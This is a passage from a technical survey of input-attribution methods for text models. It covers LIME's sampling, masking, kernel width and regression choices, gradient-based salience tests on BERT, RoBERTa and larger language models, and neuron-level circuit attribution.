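LIME gives each word a score of 1 when the model's rule depends on one word, 0.5 when it depends on two, 0.3 when it depends on three and 0.2 when it depends on four. If a model relied on all four parts of "3 out of 10", each part would score 0.2, and an ordinary word that shifts the output by 0.25 on its own would rank above all of them.

One of Mardaoui and Garreau's test models returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With equal sample weights, "food" scores about 0.7 higher than the irrelevant words, and "about" and "everything" each score about 0.2 higher. They ran the LIME package 100 times on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, and the scores matched their predictions.

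Their other case is a linear model whose inputs are TF-IDF values, which count how often a word occurs in the text and give rare words more weight. LIME's score for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's coefficient and its TF-IDF value. A word with a large coefficient but a small TF-IDF value therefore gets a small score, which supports classing LIME as a measure of contribution.

### How many copies are enough

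A score from a limited number of copies contains random error. If the linear model misses the output by σ on a typical copy, the error in each score is roughly 2.4σ/√n, where n is the number of copies. For σ = 0.3, that is about 0.07 with 100 copies, 0.02 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 3,000. In a text with 200 unimportant words, the highest score among them would typically be about 0.20 with 100 copies, 0.06 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 3,000. With 100 copies, a planted token with a true score of 0.5 would usually rank above all of them, but one with a true score of 0.1 would not.

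The rough formula also assumes many more copies than words. With 100 copies of a 200-word review, the regression has more unknown scores than data points, so the true error is larger than the formula gives.

The experiments of Bastings and colleagues show the same diminishing returns. The table gives the average precision over the nine tests.

| Model and replacement | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 3,000 copies |
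|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unknown-word token | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| BERT, deletion | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| LSTM, unknown-word token | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LSTM, deletion | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

With the unknown-word token on BERT, increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 raised precision from 0.67 to 0.98 for the single token in Toxicity, and from 0.44 to 0.70 for the ordered pair in IMDB. Increasing it to 3,000 added another 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. For the token in context in Toxicity, precision rose only from 0.54 to 0.59 between 100 and 3,000 copies, so something other than random error must cause most of those misses.

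Theory gives no useful minimum. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores are within ε of their limit with probability 1 − η if n is at least of the order of

$$\max\left\{M^2d^9e^{10/\nu^2},\ M d^5e^{5/\nu^2}\right\}\frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where M is the largest possible output and ν is the width of the closeness weighting. For a text of 20 distinct words, an M of 1 and the default ν of 0.25, this is more than 10⁸⁰ copies. They acknowledge that the bound becomes unreasonably large for long texts or small widths, and their own runs with 5,000 copies came close to the limit.

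The default number of perturbed copies differs by a factor of 100 across software packages. The original LIME package uses 5,000, and ferret, a toolkit that calls this package, uses at most 5,000. Interpreto, another toolkit, uses 100, and the basic LIME class in Captum uses 50. The two low defaults are risky for anything longer than a sentence. PAIR also warns in its documentation that LIME can be noisy on longer inputs, and lets users of the Learning Interpretability Tool raise the number of copies. Users can also score fewer units. Interpreto scores words by default but can score whole sentences instead, which would leave perhaps ten scores to estimate for a 200-word review, though users would no longer learn which words in a sentence mattered.

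### What replaces a word

Bastings and colleagues tried the unknown-word token and deletion on both networks, and also tried [MASK] on BERT. The table gives the precision with 3,000 copies and the mean rank in brackets.

| Test | BERT: unknown word | BERT: [MASK] | BERT: deletion | LSTM: unknown word | LSTM: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.98 (1) | 0.98 (1) | 0.94 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
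| SST2, token in context | 0.88 (7) | 0.62 (13) | 0.63 (13) | 0.84 (6) | 0.72 (7) |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.77 (5) | 0.78 (5) | 0.65 (4) | 0.85 (4) | 0.77 (8) |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 (2) | 0.93 (13) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.99 (1) |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.77 (97) | 0.76 (105) | 0.78 (96) | 0.66 (82) | 0.73 (76) |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.71 (56) | 0.67 (52) | 0.74 (27) | 0.80 (40) | 0.77 (50) |
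| Toxicity, single token | 1.00 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 0.94 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.59 (77) | 0.58 (80) | 0.59 (78) | 0.85 (8) | 0.96 (2) |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.78 (21) | 0.70 (12) | 0.58 (28) | 0.66 (33) | 0.70 (33) |

On BERT, the unknown-word token had higher precision than [MASK] in seven of the nine tests, but the gap was large only for the token in context in SST2 (0.88 against 0.62). The average difference over the other eight tests was less than 0.03. [MASK] had the better mean rank for the ordered pairs in IMDB and Toxicity.

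Bastings and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage: BERT does not see [MASK] while training on the classification task, and it does see the unknown-word token, partly through *word dropout*, the random replacement of words during training. The second reason fits the LSTM better than BERT, because they mention only ordinary dropout when describing BERT's training. BERT's tokenizer also rarely needs the unknown-word token, since it splits rare words into pieces.

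Bastings and colleagues report that deletion did worse on average than a replacement token. The gap is clear on BERT, but on the LSTM with 3,000 copies the two averages differ by less than 0.01. Deletion did better there on three of the six two-token tests, most clearly on the token in context in Toxicity (0.96 against 0.85). LIME removes about half of the words in an average copy, far more than the tenth that word dropout removed in the LSTM's training. One untested explanation is that a comment full of unknown words may raise a toxicity classifier's score, a side effect that deletion would avoid.

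The original package deletes words by default and removes all occurrences of a word at once, so a repeated word gets one score. Its documentation advises changing this setting if the classifier uses word order, which BERT does. With the setting changed, the package scores each position separately and replaces removed words with the string "UNKWORDZ". This string is not BERT's unknown-word token, and BERT's tokenizer would split it into several meaningless pieces. To use the configuration that did best on BERT, a user has to set the replacement string by hand. Ferret uses a mask token by default.

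### Why more copies don't find the second token

LIME often missed one of the two tokens in the token-in-context tests on BERT, even with 3,000 copies. The mean ranks indicate where the missed token was. Suppose that at least one of the two is always among the top two. With a precision of P, both are there in a share 2P − 1 of the texts and only one in the remaining 2 − 2P. If the missed token has an average rank of r, then

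$$\text{mean rank}=2(2P-1)+(2-2P)\,r$$

Solving this for r gives the following ranks for the unknown-word token. The text lengths are lower bounds, taken from the worst mean rank of any configuration on the same dataset.

| Token in context, BERT | Precision | Mean rank | Rank of the missed token | Average text length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.88 | 7 | 23 | 24 or more |
| IMDB | 0.77 | 97 | 209 | 243 or more |
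| Toxicity | 0.59 | 77 | 93 | 92 or more |

The missed token usually ranked near the bottom, whereas random error would put it around the middle. But on the LSTM with IMDB, the same calculation gives a rank of 120 in texts of about 239 tokens, as expected from chance.

A rank near the bottom means a negative score, so masking the token made the model more confident of its prediction on average. As with gradient-times-input on the ordered pair, the negative score may be faithful even though the test counts it as a mistake. The original LIME package sorts its results by absolute value rather than by support for the prediction. A token with a strongly negative score would appear near the top, so these figures may understate how often a developer using that package would find both parts of the shortcut.

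### The closeness weighting

LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, because a linear model is more likely to fit the network's behaviour near one text than everywhere. The usual measure is the *cosine distance* between a copy's mask and a mask of all ones. If s of the d words are missing, the distance is 1 − √(1 − s/d), which runs from 0 for the original to 1 for an empty text. The sample weight is

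$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The original package's default width is effectively 0.25. Its documentation gives 25, but Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the code multiplies the distance by 100 before computing the weight. Without that multiplication, the weighting would have almost no effect, since even an empty text would have a weight of 0.9992.

| Share of words missing | Weight for ν = 0.25 | Weight for ν = 25 |
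|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 1.0000 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 1.0000 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.9999 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.9998 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.9996 |

Bastings and colleagues report using the cosine distance and a width of 25, but they don't mention the factor of 100. If their code left it out, all their copies had practically the same weight, and their results are effectively for LIME without closeness weighting.

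The width can change a ranking when words are redundant. Suppose a model's output is 0.05, plus 0.8 if a text contains "superb" or "wonderful" or both, plus 0.1 if it contains "fun". The original text contains all three words. If all eight possible copies count equally, "superb" and "wonderful" score 0.4 each and "fun" scores 0.1. If the width is so small that only the original and the copies with one missing word count, "superb" and "wonderful" score 0, because either can replace the other, and "fun" ranks first with 0.1. Here a large width better shows what the model relies on, while a small width correctly describes the effect of deleting a single word.

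Mardaoui and Garreau found a real review in which the sign of a word's score depends on the width ν. The word "came" had a negative score for ν near 0.1 and a positive one for ν above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. According to ELI5, a library with its own version of LIME, neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations. By default, ELI5 uses the cosine similarity itself as the weight. A copy with three quarters of its words missing gets a weight of 0.5 if the similarity is measured on the masks, compared with 0.14 in the original package.

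How the masks are drawn also limits the effect of the kernel width. The original package chooses the number of words to remove uniformly at random, so about a tenth of the copies lack no more than a tenth of the words. Interpreto masks with a probability of 0.5 by default. If it decides this separately for each word, about 95% of the copies of a 200-word review would lack between 86 and 114 words. Practically none would be close to the original, so no width could make the explanation local.

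### Fitting a label, a logit or a probability

The regression also needs an output to predict. The original package expects probabilities, while Interpreto uses logits by default. Poerner and colleagues compared three choices of output with their variant of LIME, called LIMSSE (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Substring-based Explanations). LIMSSE runs the model on 3,000 random fragments of one to six words instead of masking words, and fits a linear model without closeness weights.

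Sampling these short fragments avoids having to choose a replacement token, and the result depends much less on chance. A 200-word document has 2²⁰⁰ possible masks but only 1,185 such fragments, so 3,000 draws cover about nine tenths of the fragments.

In the first version, the linear model predicts only whether the network assigns the fragment to a given class. In the other two, it predicts that class's logit or probability. The table shows how often the top word in a hybrid document came from a document of the predicted class.

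| Network | Yelp: label | Yelp: logit | Yelp: probability | Newsgroups: label | Newsgroups: logit | Newsgroups: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LSTM | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| CNN | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Fitting LIME to the predicted label gave the worst results every time. A fragment with a probability of 0.51 gets the same label as one with 0.99, so "decent" and "superb" can look equally important. Poerner and colleagues conclude that LIME should fit a numerical output where the model provides one.

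With LIME, the logit worked better than the probability on Yelp for four of the five networks, all except the CNN. With gradient-times-input, the probability had worked better for all five. So the better output depends on the salience method as well as the number of classes.

In a model with a single logit, the choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability can affect the ranking only if words interact. Suppose each word adds a fixed amount to the logit, and "superb" adds more than "good". A copy with "superb" but not "good" then always has a higher logit, and so a higher probability, than the same copy with the two words exchanged. By the comparison rule for two words, "superb" ranks above "good" for both outputs at any kernel width.

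When tokens interact, fitting the probability instead of the logit can change their ranking. Suppose the logit starts at 0, "film" adds 4, "fun" adds 2, and "superb" adds 6 but only if "film" is present. With all eight copies weighted equally, fitting the logit gives "superb" a score of 3 and "fun" a score of 2. Fitting the probability gives "superb" 0.005 and "fun" 0.19, because "superb" raises the probability only when it is already above 0.98.

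LIMSSE did poorly on subject-verb agreement because its fragments are short. With the GRU, both numerical versions found the subject 62% of the time, while always choosing the last word before the verb would have found it 66% of the time. LIMSSE would presumably do poorly for the same reason on the planted token pairs of Bastings and colleagues, which can be up to 50 tokens apart.

### The penalty and the selection of words

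The original package fits the scores by *ridge regression*, which penalises the sum of their squares, with penalty strength λ = 1. Mardaoui and Garreau argue that this penalty hardly matters at the default of 5,000 copies, because the error term grows with the number of copies and the penalty doesn't. With equal sample weights and many more copies than words, ridge regression multiplies every difference between two scores by about n/(n + 6λ), where n is the number of copies, so the order of the scores stays the same. The factor is about 0.999 for 5,000 copies and 0.94 for 100.

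The penalty matters most when there are fewer copies than words. Many sets of scores then fit the data equally well, and ridge regression gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. This spreads the credit for a planted token over words that happened to be missing from the same copies. The *lasso*, which penalises the sum of absolute values, sets many scores to exactly zero. This suits a shortcut of one or two tokens, but if two words are nearly always present or absent together, the lasso may keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily. Bastings and colleagues did not vary the penalty, so we can't tell from their experiments which is better for finding shortcuts.

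The package also returns only ten words by default. It fits a model to all the words and keeps those with the largest absolute scores. If the user asks for six or fewer, it switches to *forward selection*, which adds one word at a time. The user can also choose the lasso to select words. Forward selection works poorly for rules that need several words, because it picks each word by how much that word alone improves the fit. In a review with a four-part rating such as "3 out of 10", each part has a weak individual effect, so moderately emotional words could fill all six places.

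## Whether the findings hold for later and larger models

Bastings and colleagues ran their planted-shortcut tests on one LSTM design and a BERT model with 109 million parameters. Later studies have applied the same salience methods to close relatives of BERT and to language models with up to 27 billion parameters, but mostly with other tests.

### RoBERTa with masked fine-tuning

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) looked for a masking test that doesn't give a classifier text unlike what it was trained on. Their solution resembles that of Hase and colleagues. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch unchanged. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and replace that share of the tokens with the mask token, so the model is trained on texts with any number of masked tokens.

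The experiments with masked fine-tuning used two sizes of RoBERTa (125 and 355 million parameters) and 16 datasets. Masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text. On fully masked text, a model with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always picking the most common class, while the models with masked fine-tuning did equally well. In a statistical test on the network's internal values, masked texts looked consistently normal only after masked fine-tuning, apart from a few datasets at 100% masking.

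Each salience method is tested with a masking curve, but the remaining text is rescored after each round of masking. A redundant word such as "wonderful" can therefore move up the ranking once "superb" is masked. The method's score is the area between the model's performance curve and the curve for random masking. A score of 12 means performance was on average about 12 points lower than with random masking, and a negative score means the method did worse than random masking.

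Their gradient norm differs slightly from the usual one. They treat each token as a *one-hot vector*, a list with a 1 for the actual word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary, and take the gradient with respect to that list. If e_v is the embedding of word v and g_i is the usual gradient, the norm is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{v}(e_v\cdot g_i)^2}$$

Multiplying this gradient by the one-hot vector leaves only the entry for the actual word, which is the dot product of the gradient and the word embedding. The study includes both this dot product and its absolute value, which Atanasova and colleagues and Zaman and Belinkov did not compare in their studies. *Leave-one-out* is the change in the output when one token is masked.

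| Method | SST2, base | SST2, large | QNLI, base | QNLI, large | bAbI-2, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 9.8 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| Gradient-times-input, signed | −3.7 | −3.4 | −3.7 | −1.4 | 19.7 |
| Gradient-times-input, absolute | 7.1 | 5.4 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.1 | 24.4 | 25.0 | 40.3 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 15.6 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 29.1 |
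| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 49.4 | 46.1 | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 28.5 |

(QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, and bAbI-2 consists of questions about short artificial stories.)

Signed scores have a built-in advantage in this test because they identify which words support the prediction. Masking only those words can push the model towards the opposite label and its performance below that of guessing. With the smaller RoBERTa, signed leave-one-out beat its absolute version on all 16 datasets, and signed integrated gradients beat its absolute version on 15. Madsen and colleagues leave it to the reader to decide whether comparing signed and absolute scores is fair.

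For gradient-times-input, by contrast, the absolute version beat the signed one on all 16 datasets, and the signed version was worse than random on at least seven. So the size of the dot product carries information, but its sign is often misleading. Results from planting shortcuts in film reviews suggested the same for BERT, and RoBERTa, like BERT, adds word and position embeddings before normalising them.

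The norm also beat the absolute dot product on 15 of the 16 datasets, so its advantage over gradient-times-input doesn't come only from ignoring the sign. The choice between L1 and L2 again made almost no difference on the smaller model, at most 0.1 points.

Unlike in the BERT tests, integrated gradients from zero was far better than signed gradient-times-input. Setting the one-hot vector to zero removes the word embedding but leaves the position embedding. If layer normalisation made the two methods match on BERT, they should differ when the position embedding remains. The models and the test also differ from those in the BERT work, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

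The absolute version of integrated gradients and the gradient norm performed about equally well, with neither ahead on all datasets. The signed version did much better than the norm on most datasets, so on this evidence it is the better of the two for finding which words support a prediction. Leave-one-out did better still on most datasets, but some of its lead may come from masking tokens just as the test does.

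### One explanation for every generated token

A classifier makes one prediction per text, while a language model that generates text makes one for every token it writes, choosing each from tens of thousands of possible tokens. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Phi-3.5-Mini reads a report of an American football game and has to find the kicker's shortest field goal. It answers 21 yards, then adds a second sentence saying that he made three, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. A user may want to know where "21" came from or what the whole second sentence is based on, and these questions need separate explanations.

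For a generated sequence Y and a prompt X, one can explain the log-probability of the sequence, which is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(Y\mid X)=\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid X,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The gradient of the sum is the sum of the gradients, so a prompt token's gradients for different generated tokens can cancel before the norm is taken.

With long prompts, users often want a score for each sentence or example, which requires another aggregation step. The usual method is to add up the token scores, which favours long passages if the scores are norms. Taking the highest token score instead can change the ranking, as it can for words split into several tokens.

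The model chooses among many tokens, so it also matters whether one explains the chosen token alone or by comparison with an alternative, as with logit differences in classifiers.

### A known answer inside the prompt

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) designed a test with a known answer for generative models. The prompt contains ten solved examples and a new question. Nine of the examples fit two rules. In one task, "a a" becomes "a a a a", which could mean adding two letters or doubling their number. The tenth example, in which "v v v" becomes "v v v v v", shows that the rule is to add two. A good method should give this example the highest score, or at least one of the two highest, since the model must compare it with another example to identify the rule. Random picking would meet the top-one and top-two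 standards 10% and 20% of the time, respectively.

There are five tasks of this kind and a simpler one in which the model looks up a value given earlier in the prompt. Each has 360 questions. Ye and colleagues tested Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. They fine-tuned the models on each task, discarded wrong answers, and compared four methods:

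- the L1 gradient norm;
- gradient-times-input;
- integrated gradients from a zero baseline;
- erasure, which hides an example from the model and measures the drop in the answer's probability.

All the methods except integrated gradients explained the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the answer under the other rule. The gradient norm was the length of the difference between the two answers' gradients.

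Erasure did best overall. Among the gradient methods, the norm was usually the best, especially at placing the deciding example in the top two. Integrated gradients was the worst of them on all six tasks. This agrees with the BERT results, although these models are up to 250 times larger and have a different design. But the comparison with integrated gradients isn't quite fair, because it was the only method used without contrasting the two answers.

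The norm was also unreliable. No method did well on three of the tasks, in which the rule depends on a verb, an article, an adjective or the use of capitals. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, so they may do worse still on models with more than 27 billion parameters. Longer prompts caused less trouble. With Gemma-2-2B, the gradient methods did about as well or better with 50 or 100 examples as with ten, even though a random choice was less likely to succeed. All the methods except gradient-times-input favoured examples at the beginning or end of the prompt on some tasks.

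Some apparent failures may arise because the deciding example, which is scored as the correct answer, had little effect on the model's output. Ye and colleagues removed the deciding example and found that Gemma-2-2B often favoured one rule. In a task where the answer is either the letter in a certain position or the odd one out, it still answered 98% of the questions correctly when position was the right rule, but only 0.5% when it was not. The model therefore barely needed the deciding example for about half of the questions, and a faithful method would not necessarily rank it first. Erasure ranked it first 56% of the time on this task, but 92% of the time on the task with adding and doubling, where the model's preference was weaker. Zhou and colleagues guard against this problem by requiring that the model be unable to succeed without the planted signals. However, Gemma's preference was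 also fairly weak in the task with adjectives and capitals, and erasure ranked the deciding example first only 51% of the time there.

On the task with adding and doubling, Ye and colleagues also let a chat version of Gemma-2-27B reason step by step before answering. They explained only the final answer and ranked only the examples, ignoring the scores of the reasoning text. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for two ways of combining token scores into a score for each example.

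| Method | Sum: ranked first | Sum: in top two | Maximum: ranked first | Maximum: in top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 12.4 | 37.6 | 14.5 | 33.3 |
| Gradient-times-input | 14.9 | 29.8 | 9.9 | 31.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9 | 22.7 | 9.9 | 22.3 |
| Erasure | 11.3 | 17.4 | 11.3 | 17.4 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the norm remains superior. It did rank the deciding example in the top two more often, but gradient-times-input ranked that example first more often when they summed the scores. All the first-place figures are close to the 10% expected by chance. Even with 360 questions, an accuracy of 12% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the order of the methods on first place is weak evidence that one is better than another.

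The model may have used its written reasoning in place of the examples when producing the answer. Erasure assigned 82% of its total score to the reasoning text, the norm 35% and gradient-times-input 23%. Once the model has written "add two", it can finish the answer without using the example that revealed the rule. An explanation of the last step alone would then correctly identify the reasoning as important, but finding the example would require a separate explanation of the reasoning.

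It is unclear why the norm also beats gradient-times-input on these models. Ye and colleagues suggest that the length of an embedding mostly reflects properties such as word frequency, which don't help here. The explanation based on BERT's first normalisation doesn't directly apply, because Llama, Gemma and Mistral add no position embeddings to the word embeddings and normalise only the copy of a vector that each block reads. The original vector continues along the residual connection, so the scale of an embedding can affect the output, and the dot product of the gradient and the full embedding need not be zero.

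Ye and colleagues suspect that the problem with integrated gradients lies in its path. Halfway between a zero vector and a prompt, the embeddings may no longer represent the prompt's task, so the gradients there would explain something else. On Gemma-2-2B, a padding token was an even worse baseline than zero. Madsen and colleagues, who developed Steerling-8B, use [MASK] as the baseline because their model, unlike Gemma, learned to treat it as missing information.

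### The gradient norm as the method to beat

Researchers working on generative models now often include the gradient norm as a baseline for new methods, but this is limited evidence in its favor. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for example, use the L1 norm but cite papers on gradients from 2013 to 2017 for it rather than the tests with planted shortcuts. They also didn't test gradient-times-input or integrated gradients, so their results can't show whether the norm was the best gradient method.

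Their own method, AT2, uses *attention weights*, the numbers that determine how much each attention head takes from each earlier token. Averaging these weights over all heads gives unreliable scores, so AT2 learns a coefficient for each head by hiding random parts of prompts and recording how the probability of the response changes. Learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but AT2 can then score a new response without hiding parts of its prompt.

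The tests of AT2 used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini on summaries and questions about documents, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on how its answers depend on its written reasoning. One measure was the drop in the response's log-probability when the five highest-scored tokens or sentences were hidden. The other was how well the scores predicted the effects of hiding random sets of tokens or sentences. AT2 consistently beat the gradient norm on both measures. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many masked copies of each prompt, a method close to LIME.

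Both measures reward a method for predicting the effects of masking, which AT2 was trained to do. The second also adds up scores, which puts the norm at a disadvantage because it can't give a negative score to a sentence that makes the response less likely. The norm's worse results therefore show that it predicts masking effects less well than a method trained to do so, but not how well it would find a shortcut.

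*GrAInS* (2025) contradicts the results of Ye and colleagues on integrated gradients. It uses salience scores to select tokens from which to build *steering vectors*, which are added to a model's internal values to change its behaviour. It compared integrated gradients with plain gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients was the most reliable of the three, both for language models and for models that also process images. However, the paper defines the plain gradient only as a vector, without a norm, a mean or any other aggregation. Choosing tokens that are useful for steering is also a different task from finding the one example that settles a rule, so both results may be right.

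### Neurons instead of words

We can also ask which parts inside a network produced an output. A *neuron* here is a single value in a layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately. Its gradient is a single number, so the L1 and L2 norms both equal its absolute value, and there is no aggregation method to choose. The choice of output, baseline and path still matters.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between "is" and "are" by explaining the difference between the two words' logits. They used "the parent" as the baseline for "the parents", since it is a natural text that differs only in the relevant feature. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their average values, and checked whether the logit difference remained. Such a set of parts, with their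 connections, is called a *circuit*.

Integrated gradients has at least three versions for a neuron y inside a network:

- *Conductance* moves the input from the baseline to the actual text. At each step, it multiplies the gradient with respect to y by the change in y during that step.
- *IG-inputs* also moves the input, but it averages the gradients first and multiplies the average by the total change in y.
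- *IG-activations* leaves the input alone and moves only y from its baseline value to its actual value.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1 and two neurons compute y = max(0, 2x − 1) and w = x. The output is y · w, which rises from 0 to 1.

| Version | Score of y | Score of w | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
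| IG-activations | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Single gradient at x = 1, times the change | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the conductance scores add up to the change in the output. IG-inputs underestimates y's effect, because y changes only in the second half of the path and the average includes gradients from the first half. IG-activations moves each neuron while the other is already at its final value, so it counts their joint effect twice and doesn't show which matters more. Arora and colleagues consider conductance the most principled version, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it.

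They compare the others on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether a method finds the parts of a model that matter for a task. The scores in the table are for connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks, not individual neurons, and measure how far circuits of different sizes deviate from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better. The table leaves out two of the benchmark's five tasks because every method except random choice scored 0.01 or less on them.

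| Method | Multiple choice | Science questions, easy | Science questions, hard | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG-activations | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

IG-activations was twice as far off on average as the single gradient, even though it needs several gradients per example. The single gradient here is multiplied by the difference from the baseline, so the result supports gradient-times-input with a well-chosen baseline, not the gradient norm. Integration helped slightly when the benchmark scored the heads and blocks themselves instead of their connections, lowering the average from 0.45 to 0.41.

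RelP adds two fixes to those that Ali and colleagues made to gradient-times-input. It treats part of the activation function as a constant, and it halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two values that both depend on the input. For example, the product 2x · 3x at x = 1 is 6, but its gradient is 12, so gradient-times-input gives twice the output. Halving the gradient gives the correct value of 6.

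In the tests with individual neurons, RelP beat IG-activations while using one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb almost perfectly. The choice of which model parts to build circuits from mattered even more than the method. With IG-activations, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the outputs of the same blocks, which combine those neurons.

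*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that learns the ranking directly. The method gives every part of the model a score and improves the scores over many training steps. Each step draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scored parts, gives the others their values from the baseline text, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original output. The paper proves that the first adjustment amounts to gradient-times-input, up to a constant shift that doesn't affect the ranking. Averaged over the random draws, one training step gives a version of integrated gradients.

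The method leads the benchmark's official ranking with 5.6 points, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and it beat the researchers' own tuned versions of gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. This ranking uses a different measure, in which higher is better. The measure divides a circuit's logit difference by the full model's and averages the result across circuit sizes, so a circuit that behaves exactly like the model at every size scores 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits exaggerate the behaviour, because they leave out parts that work against it. *Matryoshka Attribution* acknowledges that the measure has no upper limit and adds a second measure, based on how often a circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one, with more weight on small circuits. The learned ranking also did well on that measure.
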